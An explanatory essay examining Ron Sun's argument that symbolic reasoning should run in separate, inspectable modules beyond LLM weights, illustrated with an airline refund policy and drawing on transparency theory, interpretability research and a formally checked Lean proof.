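# Why some argue that symbolic reasoning should be kept out of language models' weights

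## What it means to train a symbolic process into a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. They usually train it further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. LLMs write, translate, program and answer questions, and organisations also use them to make decisions, such as whether a claim is valid or a customer gets a refund. Many of these decisions follow written rules. AI researchers disagree about whether the LLM should learn those rules or call on separate software that holds them. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, argues for separate software, and he would keep it even if LLMs became able to do all of the reasoning themselves.

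### Weights and rules

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, and each link carries a number, its weight. How active a unit becomes depends on the activity of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its link and then added up. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that modern networks can have trillions of these adjustable numbers and that developers routinely train LLMs on trillions of tokens. Given some text *x*, an LLM computes a probability for every token that might come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply *y* of *T* tokens is therefore a product:

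p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The weights determine every factor in it.

Training sets the weights by repeated correction, without anyone picking the individual values. The network computes probabilities for the next token in some existing text. The loss, −ln *p*, measures how far the prediction fell short, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and training moves every weight a little in that direction.

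Writing a rule is a different sort of act. Take an airline with this refund policy:

- **R1.** Refund the ticket if the passenger cancels at least 14 days before departure and the fare is not basic.
- **R2.** Refund the ticket if the passenger has a medical certificate.
- **R3.** Otherwise, refuse.

Ana cancels a standard fare ten days before departure and has no certificate. R1 fails because ten is less than fourteen, and R2 fails because she has no certificate. R3 applies, and the airline refuses.

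In a few minutes, a programmer could put the policy into a rule engine, a program that stores rules and applies them to the facts of a case. Or the airline could collect several thousand past decisions, write each one as a short description ending in "refund" or "refuse", and train an LLM on them. At first, the LLM might give "refuse" a probability of 0.6 on a case like Ana's, for a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. After many rounds of correction, the probability might be 0.99 and the loss about 0.01. Nobody enters the number 14 during this process. It appears in the examples only as a pattern in which refunds without a certificate stop below 14 days, and the training procedure produces whatever in the weights represents "at least 14 days".

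### Three places where a symbolic process can run

The decision in Ana's case is a small symbolic process, meaning a computation that applies explicit rules to explicit, discrete symbols. Proofs and runs of ordinary computer programs are also symbolic processes. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) distinguishes two ways of representing a concept. In a localist representation, the concept has its own discrete identifier, as when a database field reads either "basic" or "standard". Neural networks mostly work with distributed representations, in which a concept is a vector, a list of continuous values that need not mean anything individually.

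The rules matter as much as the symbols. In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, the psychologist Sloman (1996) described a "rule based" system of thought that operates on structures with logical content and variables. R1 has variables in this sense. It has a slot for the number of days, with no mention of Ana or the number ten, and it works the same way whatever fills the slot. Symbolic processes are exact because their rules work this way. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the example of a network that has learned the function f(x) = x. Its answer should be exact for every x, however far from the training examples, and a symbolic version achieves this easily.

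A symbolic process is *trained in* when an LLM's weights acquire it by learning. The refund LLM is a simple example. Griffiths and colleagues point out that LLMs are increasingly fluent in programming languages, which are highly symbolic. A process also counts as trained in when developers translate a logical rule into the loss, so that the loss rises whenever the network's outputs break the rule, as in the Logic Tensor Networks that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe. The rule shapes the learning, but the weights are still learned. Reasoning that an LLM writes out before it answers, such as "ten days is fewer than fourteen, so R1 does not apply", counts too, because the weights produce every word of it even though it looks like the work of a rule engine.

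A process is *compiled in* when a program calculates the weights from a known procedure, without any learning. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions are designed to correspond to operations in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Compiling and training can be hard to separate when a method uses both. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) starts from an algorithm compiled in this way, then trains an existing LLM, layer by layer, to reproduce the compiled network's internal representations. The algorithm counts as trained in here because the LLM learned it, even though a compiler produced the network it learned from.

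The process can also stay out of the weights and run in a *symbolic module*, a component outside the LLM such as a rule engine, a logic solver or a proof checker. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Sheth, Roy and Gaur, 2023) describes pipelines in which an LLM splits a query into tasks, passes each task to a suitable tool, such as a mathematics solver, and turns the results back into ordinary language. For Ana, the LLM would read her email and output three facts: days = 10, fare = standard, certificate = no. The engine would return "refuse, R3", and the LLM would write the reply. Translating the email into those facts, a step called formalisation, would still depend on the weights, but the engine would compare ten with fourteen.

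These options date back to at least the 1990s. In the position paper *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, Sun recalls that a volume he co-edited that decade listed ways to combine neural and symbolic processing, including embedding the symbols in an ordinary network and connecting separate modules. He complains that many such combinations have been ad hoc, and he proposes a principle from psychology for choosing among them.

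### Implicit and explicit processes

Dual-process theory holds that human thought consists of two distinct kinds of process. *Implicit* processes are intuitive and associative, and the thinker cannot report their steps. For example, a person recognises a friend's face without being able to say how. *Explicit* processes, such as long division, are deliberate and largely governed by rules, and the thinker can report their steps. Psychologists have used many pairs of names for roughly this contrast, and Evans (2008) collected them in a table. The best known is System 1 and System 2, terms that Stanovich and West introduced and Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

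In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) traces the modern theory to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s. Given a logical puzzle, their subjects regularly failed to apply rules that they could state when asked, and the reasons they later gave for their choices often had little to do with what had driven those choices. Sloman instead pointed out that people can hold two conflicting answers at once, one from a rule and one from intuition, and he took this as a sign that two systems had produced them.

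AI researchers borrowed the scheme and usually treat neural networks as System 1 and symbolic systems as System 2. Sheth and colleagues state this pairing explicitly. According to the review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Kautz likens the pairing to a design in which a neural system translates a problem into symbols and calls a symbolic system when needed. Kahneman came close to endorsing the pairing at an AI conference in 2020, where, according to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, he said that System 1 "certainly knows language" and that System 2 involves some manipulation of symbols.

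Roitman, however, calls LLMs "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text slowly, one token at a time, and can reason at length before they answer. The models he counts as System 1 return a decision in one or a few passes through the network. He offers this as an analogy about how models compute and makes no claim about minds. The two readings classify LLMs differently because they are based on different criteria.

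Sun's version of the theory separates the two kinds of process outwardly by how people behave and what they experience, and inwardly by representation (distributed or symbolic) and processing (approximate or precise). He does not use speed as the criterion. In his position paper, he adds that intuition is sometimes slow, and that implicit processes are generally not the faster kind where factual knowledge is concerned. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of type 1 and type 2 processing* also uses criteria other than speed. It defines the intuitive kind by its autonomy and the deliberate kind by the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's picture of the real world. Some psychologists doubt that there are two distinct kinds.

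For the airline, Sun's criterion of dividing systems by representation and processing is more useful than dividing them by speed. According to Roitman, an LLM typically takes between half a second and five seconds to make a decision. A rule engine can check three conditions in a tiny fraction of that time, so dividing by speed would make the engine the intuitive system and the LLM the deliberate one. Sun's criterion separates them by how they work, since the engine applies written rules to discrete symbols while the LLM computes with vectors and learned weights.

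### Two systems with the same answers

Suppose the airline runs both the engine that holds R1 to R3 and the LLM trained on past decisions, and the two always give the same answer.

A neural network can predict the outputs of a set of rules accurately without having learned all the rules. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon on a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Eligibility depended on six conditions. The researchers generated cases from the rules and trained neural networks, far smaller than an LLM, on 2,400 of them. The networks were about 99% accurate on new cases of the same sort. The researchers then built test cases in which only one condition was in doubt. Accuracy was between 50% and 53% when that condition was whether the applicant had reached pensionable age,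 and 50%, no better than chance, when it was the distance to the hospital.

The networks could neglect two of the six conditions because applicants who failed tended to fail several together, about four on average in the 1993 cases. A system using only four conditions could therefore classify almost 99% of cases correctly. Training on more of the same data, 50,000 cases, raised accuracy on the two neglected conditions only to between 60% and 67%. When the networks were instead trained on 50,000 cases in which each rejected applicant failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored 98.5% on age and 97.2% on distance. An airline's records could cause the same problem. If nearly all the passengers who cancelled late also held basic fares, an LLM could match the records very well by refusing refunds on basic fares, and it would then refund Ana.

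But the assumption has some support. Steging and colleagues also studied a part of Dutch tort law with ten yes-or-no features, which make 1,024 possible cases. Networks with one or two hidden layers, trained on all of them, reproduced the legal outcome every time. The refund policy is of similar size. With departures up to a year away, there are 366 possible day counts, two classes of fare, and a certificate or none, which makes 1,464 combinations. Someone could train a model on all of them and check its answer to each, but could not check every way passengers might word their emails.

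Griffiths and colleagues use three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr. The *computational* level describes the problem a system solves, the *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and the *implementation* level describes their physical form. If the engine and the LLM both map days, fare and certificate onto "refund" or "refuse" in the same way, they are identical at the computational level. They may still differ at the algorithmic level, because behaviour that fits a set of rules can come from a mechanism that applies those rules or from one that approximates them extremely well by other means. Correct answers alone can't show which kind the LLM has. It might even contain something very like R1, but somebody would have to look inside it to find out.

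It is easy to trace how the engine reached its decision. The condition that Ana failed is a line of text containing the number 14, and a log can record that the engine tested that line and then applied R3. In the LLM, whatever does the same job is somewhere in the weights, unlabelled, in a form that no one chose. Ana gets the same refusal from both, so the remaining question is what the airline, Ana, or an official who hears her complaint would gain from having it come from the engine.

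## Ron Sun's argument for a separate symbolic system

Sun argues for a separate symbolic system because people want AI systems to be transparent, trackable, controllable and explainable. He says a separate symbolic system has these properties and ordinary LLMs lack them. He makes this argument in one subsection of *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, a paper mostly about where LLMs fit in a model of the human mind. He grants that LLMs might one day capture all symbolic processing, but still concludes that "all symbolic processes should not be forced (e.g., trained) into LLMs".

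Earlier the same year, Sun had relied more on LLMs' shortcomings. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) listed limited abstract reasoning, limited memory and unreliable output, and proposed explicit processes partly as a remedy. That argument weakens as models improve. His later argument grants that LLMs may learn everything, so it should still apply to the airline's refund LLM, which already gives the same answers as the rule engine.

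### Two readings of "all"

Sun's conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that developers should train no symbolic processes into an LLM, or only that they should not train in all of them. Leaving out a single process would satisfy the weaker reading, so that reading needs a further criterion for choosing which processes to leave out.

Sun's other work supports the weaker reading. Clarion, his computational model of the mind, has a symbolic top level and a neural bottom level. In what he calls top-down learning, the neural level assimilates knowledge already in the symbolic level, and *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* itself includes this kind of learning. In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, Sun (2025) puts LLMs at the bottom level and specifies how they acquire the knowledge. For rules about action, the top level supplies rewards while the LLM is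 fine-tuned (trained further). For factual knowledge, the LLM learns from examples. Sun also allows the top level to write the knowledge into a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

A defender of the strict reading could reply that a rule stops being a symbolic process once a network has learned it. Sun does compare LLMs with chess masters, who may see a good move before they analyse anything. But if everything an LLM learns in training counts as intuition, nobody can train a symbolic process into one, and the strict reading forbids something that is already impossible.

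Top-down learning also leaves the original rules in place. In a 1994 passage that he quotes in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, Sun wrote that the knowledge at the two levels "overlaps substantially". An airline following this model could keep R1 to R3 in an engine, use the engine's decisions to fine-tune its LLM, and run both. The LLM would then have learned the refund policy, and Sun would have no reason to object as long as the engine stayed in use. If the LLM decided every case and the engine went unused, the engine would not help Ana.

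### The argument from what people want

Sun presents the four properties as third-person considerations, meaning that they matter to the people who build, use or oversee a system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want AI systems to be transparent, trackable, controllable and explainable.
2. Ordinary LLMs lack these properties.
3. A separate symbolic system that interacts with an LLM has them.
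4. Therefore, a separate symbolic system is desirable, even if an LLM could do the same reasoning.

Sun lists the properties without defining them. Roughly, a system is transparent if people can see how it works in general, and trackable if they can follow the steps and sources that led to a particular output. It is controllable if they can change or stop a behaviour and predict what else will change. It is explainable if someone can give reasons for its outputs that accurately describe the process and that the person asking can understand.

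On looser definitions, LLMs would already have these properties. If transparency meant only access to a system's internals, an LLM with published weights would be transparent, because anyone can read every number in it. An operator can switch an LLM off, which is a kind of control, and the refund LLM will readily give Ana a reason if she asks. The claim that LLMs lack the properties is therefore plausible only on fairly demanding definitions, and symbolic systems have to meet the same ones. An engine with three rules would meet them easily, but one with thirty thousand interacting rules might not.

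The conclusion also depends on three assumptions that Sun leaves unstated.

To extend his complaint about ordinary LLMs in 2024 to the future LLMs in his concession, Sun has to assume that an LLM capable of all symbolic reasoning would be as hard to inspect as its predecessors. His 2025 paper lends this some support. In it, he considers the objection that models such as DeepSeek R1 must have gone beyond intuition because they perform very well on complex mathematical reasoning. He replies that people can train their intuition on such tasks too, as when an experienced logician reasons correctly without consciously going through the steps. If he is right, better reasoning does not by itself make a process easier to inspect. But the comparison with logicians doesn't rule out that researchers might still learn to read the weights, or that developers might train LLMs whose written reasoning reliably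 matches what produced the answer.

Sun's argument also depends on the whole system having the module's properties. Suppose Ana does send a letter from her doctor, but the LLM doesn't classify it as a medical certificate. The engine receives "certificate = no", applies R3 and records every step correctly. But the only step that Ana disputes took place inside the LLM. In the 2025 version of Clarion, a weighted random choice also determines whether an action comes from the rules or an LLM. Being able to inspect the module therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the system's decisions.

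Finally, the benefits of a separate system have to outweigh its drawbacks. An airline might agree that such a system is desirable, in that it has something in its favour, and still decide against it. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and the LLM can make mistakes when it translates an email into facts. These drawbacks are small for a policy of three rules, but they grow with the amount of knowledge the rules have to cover.

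Sun's argument does supply the criterion that the weaker reading lacked. It gives developers a reason to keep a process outside the LLM when someone wants to inspect, follow, change or explain it. Refund decisions clearly qualify. The argument gives developers little reason to keep spelling rules in a separate module, because few people will ever ask an LLM to explain why it doubled a consonant.

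### What the system itself would gain

Sun also makes an argument that he calls first-person because it concerns what explicit processes do for the mind or agent that has them. The benefits he names are metacognitive control, flexibility without retraining, and one-shot learning.

Clarion has a subsystem for metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. In an example from Sun's 2025 paper, somebody asks an agent in an unfamiliar house to bring a knife. The agent has no relevant explicit knowledge, so it prompts an LLM, which suggests trying the kitchen. If the whole attempt fails or takes too many steps, explicit rules in the metacognitive subsystem direct an LLM to review what went wrong. The agent stores the review as text and uses it in the next attempt.

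In discussing flexibility in his January 2024 paper, Sun compares an explicit level with instruction tuning, in which developers train an LLM further on examples of instructions and good responses. He expects an explicit level to achieve similar results without repeated tuning and to adapt immediately when the situation changes. One-shot learning means learning something from a single example or instruction, whereas training a network usually takes many small corrections. For example, if the owner of the house mentions that the knives are in the garage, the agent can store that sentence and act on it the same day.

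This argument and the one about what people want can fail independently. LLMs can already follow a new rule in a prompt without retraining, and Sun himself includes learning from prompts among the ways his LLMs acquire knowledge. As LLMs get better at this, an agent gains less from a separate explicit level, but an auditor still has as much reason to ask for rules she can read. Conversely, if researchers made LLMs fully open to inspection, the argument about what people want would fail, but a separate level might still help an agent learn from a single remark.

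The two arguments draw on some of the same facts. When the airline changes 14 days to 21 in its engine, the system adapts without retraining, and the airline also controls what the system does. That edit should be counted only once when adding up the advantages of a separate module.

They differ most in how far they depend on psychology. Sun models explicit processes on the human mind and regards Clarion as well validated. In his 2025 paper, he writes that it accounts for a wider range of psychological findings than other such models. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) credits Clarion with a plausible account of how explicit knowledge can grow out of implicit knowledge, but finds that in practice it has simulated fewer human behaviours and cognitive processes than ACT-R, a rival model. This dispute doesn't matter to an airline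 that wants auditable refunds, because R1 is equally readable however many levels the human mind has.

Sun's position paper argues that users may find a system easier to understand if it is modeled on human psychology. It is doubtful that this would make the system explainable, because people's accounts of their own choices can be wrong, as Wason and Evans found, and a faithful model of the human mind might give equally unreliable ones.

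Researchers also disagree about which part of the mind an LLM resembles. In Sun's scheme, the LLM serves as intuition, and the explicit level queries it in a kind of inner dialogue. The philosopher Cameron Buckner explores the idea that LLMs could instead perform some of the roles of inner speech, which helps children develop their thinking and adults solve problems. Both still treat the LLM as one component among several.

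### Two related proposals

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, base a similar design on a much longer list of requirements. Doug Lenat led the development of Cyc, a large symbolic system of hand-written common-sense knowledge, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and critic of purely neural AI. They list 16 capabilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where errors have serious consequences. Many are forms of reasoning, such as deduction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. Others are practical, such as being fast enough.

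A few of Lenat and Marcus's requirements for trustworthy AI are close to Sun's four properties but more exact. A trustworthy AI should be able to recount its reasoning for any answer. If a user keeps asking "why?", the replies should eventually reach first principles or facts that the system takes as given, and every piece of evidence along the way should have a known source. The system should revise earlier answers when new information contradicts them. Everyone it affects should be able to inspect the ethical principles it currently follows. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that their standard for explanation is higher than the one people usually apply to each other, but they regard it as normal in science and in important decisions, such as those about health care or finance. Sun's argument is probably strongest in these areas.

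They illustrate the standard by asking a logic system whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The available rules include "people love their children", "when someone you love achieves something significant, it makes you happy" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The system assumes the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with the rules and facts, one step at a time, until it derives a contradiction. It then concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps serves as the answer to "why?".

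Each step is logically valid, but the rules hold only by default, because some parents do not love their children. The argument is therefore strong but does not prove its conclusion. Someone who doubts the conclusion can still follow the steps to find the rule they dispute.

Lenat and Marcus also describe a medical project that Cyc's makers carried out with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had linked mutations in patients' DNA to their diseases, but the correlations were extremely noisy. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain ran from a mutation to a neighbouring gene, then to that gene's protein, and eventually to a disturbance in bone that led to early osteoporosis. Unlike a bare correlation, these chains had intermediate steps, which usually implied other things that researchers could check in the patient database, such as slightly raised levels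 of active vitamin D.

But Cyc's chain explained the disease, not how the statistical program had found the correlation. Sun includes explaining the LLM's results among the jobs of the explicit level, and the same limit would apply there. If an LLM refused Ana's refund and a symbolic module then found rules that justified the refusal, its explanation might be legally sound but false as an account of what the LLM did.

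Much of Lenat and Marcus's case depends on failures of the LLMs of 2023, such as an invented journal article and a chatbot that could not tell whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Better models can remove those failures. Their demand for sources and an auditable line of reasoning is closer to Sun's argument, because correct answers alone do not meet it. Like Sun, Lenat and Marcus do not object to training itself. They suggest that Cyc could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for training future LLMs. The conclusions of symbolic reasoning would then end up in the weights, while the reasons for them would stay in Cyc.

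Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It has three core components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

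The airline's specification might be that no refund goes out unless R1 or R2 holds. The world model would describe how the word "refund" in the LLM's output turns into a bank transfer, and the verifier would have to prove that no transfer could break the specification. The easiest way to make this provable would be to have a small program between the LLM and the bank block any payment the policy does not allow. The proof would be only as good as the world model. If staff could also trigger refunds from another screen, and the world model left that screen out, the guarantee would not cover those refunds.

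In this arrangement, explicit symbols surround the LLM but do not have to replace its reasoning. The LLM could decide cases by any means, and the airline would still have firm control over one kind of outcome, because the program blocks improper payments. This would not help Ana, because the program does not block improper refusals. Even with a second check for refusals, the proof would cover only what the system does, not how the LLM reached its decision. At least part of what Sun means by controllability is therefore available without the other three properties and without moving any reasoning out of the weights.

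### If LLMs keep improving

Sun describes the opposing view, that better LLMs will make separate symbolic systems unnecessary, without naming anyone who holds it. His January 2024 paper refers only to people who think that more data alone can overcome the limits of LLMs. Lenat and Marcus attribute something similar to most of the field, saying that almost all AI researchers and developers abandoned or trivialised explicit symbols in favour of neural networks. They add that this was understandable because the symbolic route was so arduous. People may well avoid writing millions of rules by hand without believing that rules are useless.

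Researchers disagree about whether a neural network can develop deliberate reasoning. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) shares Sun's classification, calling LLMs System 1 machines by design, and leaves open whether reasoning from explicit knowledge can emerge in a purely associative system. Sun's argument from what people want does not depend on the answer, because he already grants that LLMs may come to do all such reasoning.

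Sun can accept that better LLMs would make symbolic systems unnecessary for getting correct answers, but he has to reject the claim that those LLMs will themselves be transparent, trackable, controllable and explainable. High scores on reasoning tests are poor evidence for that claim. An LLM could decide every refund case correctly even if nobody at the airline could change its 14-day limit to 21 days and be sure that everything else would stay the same.

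## Transparency: seeing how a system works

So far, transparency has meant only that people can see how a system works in general. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use the word either for a property of an AI system or for what humans can know about it. For Sun's argument, it has to describe what somebody can see. A rule engine may be clear to the programmer who wrote it but opaque to Ana.

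### Simulating a model and reading its parts

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He split transparency into three properties.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The refund engine is simulatable, since anyone can apply R1 to R3 to Ana's booking in under a minute. The refund LLM isn't, because an ordinary LLM needs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce a token. Even with a billion weights, which is small for an LLM, someone doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 years per token. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacities are limited enough that people could disagree about it by only a few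 orders of magnitude. That disagreement is too small to change the result here, since 32 years is seven orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

Rule-based systems can also be too large to understand. Lipton concludes that they are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even when following one case from the root of a decision tree to a leaf takes a dozen steps, the whole tree may have thousands of branches. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of models that are meant to be readable, caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that people can still simulate them.

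A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, the 14 in R1 is a notice period, and "basic" is a kind of ticket. An engine with thirty thousand rules could still be decomposable even if it were no longer simulatable. But parts that are easy to read can still be misleading. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes age. Similarly, under R3 the engine refuses "otherwise", and the meaning of that word depends on every other rule in the list. Individual weights in an LLM usually have no intuitive explanation.

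*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, means understanding how the model learns. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on new datasets. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The refund engine never learned anything, so this property hardly applies to it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the phrase differently, to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. That definition is loose enough to include an LLM with published weights.

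Lipton also remarks that humans have none of these forms of transparency. An airline that trusts its claims staff might ask why it should demand more of software. But Sun is comparing two ways of building software, and if one is easier to see into, the staff's opacity is no reason to choose the other.

### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel objects that being able to trace one input to its output does not make a system transparent. A program might have only one path that is easy to trace, such as one that immediately produces an error message. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge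 of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. A system can have any one of these without the others.

The refund engine is functionally transparent because R1 to R3 are its algorithm, but it might still lack structural transparency. Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors previously unknown in their field by computing the same function with two standard software packages and comparing the results. The airline's engine could contain a similar error if it used a ready-made function to count the days between two dates, and that function used a different time zone. If a passenger cancelled exactly 14 days ahead by her own clock, the engine might count 13. People who knew the policy could still be unaware that the code departed from it. A log of that run, with the dates and the count, would help someone find the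 mistake.

Functional transparency can also decline over time. Creel notes that climate models accumulate *kludges*, local fixes that make the software work but have no principled justification. Similarly, a twenty-year-old rule engine may contain a rule that someone added to settle a complaint about a single charter flight. Once enough of these rules build up, the policy in the manual no longer describes what the engine does.

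An engineer's knowledge of the LLM has different gaps. She can read the code that runs it and, if she has the weights, record the activity of every unit while it processes Ana's email. She also knows the algorithm that trained it, but she doesn't know the algorithm it learned. Creel makes this point about neural networks generally, arguing that someone with the weights and the input could in principle trace every neuron's response and still not know why the network classifies things as it does or how much each neuron contributes.

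That is why publishing an LLM's weights does not make it transparent. The engineer can use them to reproduce every probability, but she cannot look up whether the refund LLM uses a 14-day limit. Steging and colleagues had every weight of their welfare networks and still needed specially built test cases to expose the two neglected conditions. Sun's premise that ordinary LLMs lack transparency is therefore correct in the functional sense, which is the sense his argument depends on. It could stop being correct if researchers become able to work backwards well enough from the weights to the algorithm.

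### What researchers can recover from the weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. This is difficult because single neurons tend to respond to mixtures of things that match no human concept. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the LLM's activity using a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. With luck, each feature corresponds to one concept. Researchers then trace how features influence one another and call the resulting diagram a circuit.

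*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how far this work had got by late 2025. Marks and colleagues (2025) could build circuits out of such features, but explaining a behaviour took thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) obtained readable circuits, called attribution graphs, for a variety of behaviours in production models. Their method did not fully explain attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. The links meant to hold across all inputs were also noisy, so the researchers had to compute a new graph for each prompt to get a clean one.

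Because a graph for one prompt describes only one run, an official who wants to know how the refund LLM treats late cancellations in general would have to collect graphs for many emails and guess at what they have in common. Gao and colleagues add that these circuits may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose, because the methods leave out complex computations that nobody fully understands.

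Still, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that intermediate symbolic representations have emerged inside LLMs although neither their design nor their training explicitly requires them. Finding something close to R1 in the refund LLM would be a real advance, but the official would also need to know that nothing else in the network affects refunds, and understanding only part of the network can't establish that.

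### Networks that developers build to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a network readable from the start. In an ordinary, or dense, LLM, nearly every weight is nonzero, so nearly all the parts of the network are connected to each other. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models.

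The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it while the rest was held at its average activity. At the same level of general performance, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models'. When the researchers disabled only the parts in a circuit, performance on its task collapsed, which is good evidence that the model relied on them.

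The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine links. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened. Another neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and compares the result with a threshold. Knowing this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make an error, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Functional transparency lets someone who knows the rule predict failures on inputs that nobody has tried, which an auditor of the refund LLM would want to do.

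Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They had not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable LLMs. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes.

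A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, but that the same was not true of dense models. The sparse networks therefore have a good deal of Lipton's decomposability.

These results partly weaken and partly support Sun's argument. They suggest that opacity comes from how developers usually train networks, not from computing with weights itself. A network compiled from a known program is another exception, since its makers begin with the algorithm. But no airline would pay a hundred times as much for computing to get a weaker model that it could only partly read. Gao and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to use sparse models to interpret existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one,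 with a translation between the two at each layer. When they altered the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model, the dense model's choice shifted as they expected. They acknowledge, however, that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

The comparison also assumes that symbolic systems are transparent. The refund engine is only weak evidence for this because it is tiny. The hardest case so far is a mathematical proof.

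The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. He did not write a conventional paper explaining it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and that Alpöge admitted he did not yet understand all of its arguments. The files are in Lean, a programming language for stating mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every inference.

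The arrangement resembles the one Sun recommends, in which an LLM finds ideas and a separate symbolic module checks them. A small program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The day after the release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement, which lists several independent checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

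The proof's text is entirely symbolic, but somebody reading one line a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost a century to finish it. Creel had already pointed out that every step of a computer-aided proof may be transparent, yet the whole is opaque in practice if reading all the steps would take longer than a lifetime. The files also contained little explanation of what the steps were for. Only one had any comments, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese news report. Volunteers worked out that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the text, while the rest builds the tools it needs. They tried to shrink the proof by deleting everything the theorem did not use, but that would have removed only about 8%.

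Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, again with Claude's help. One, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, independently checked the compact version and found no errors.

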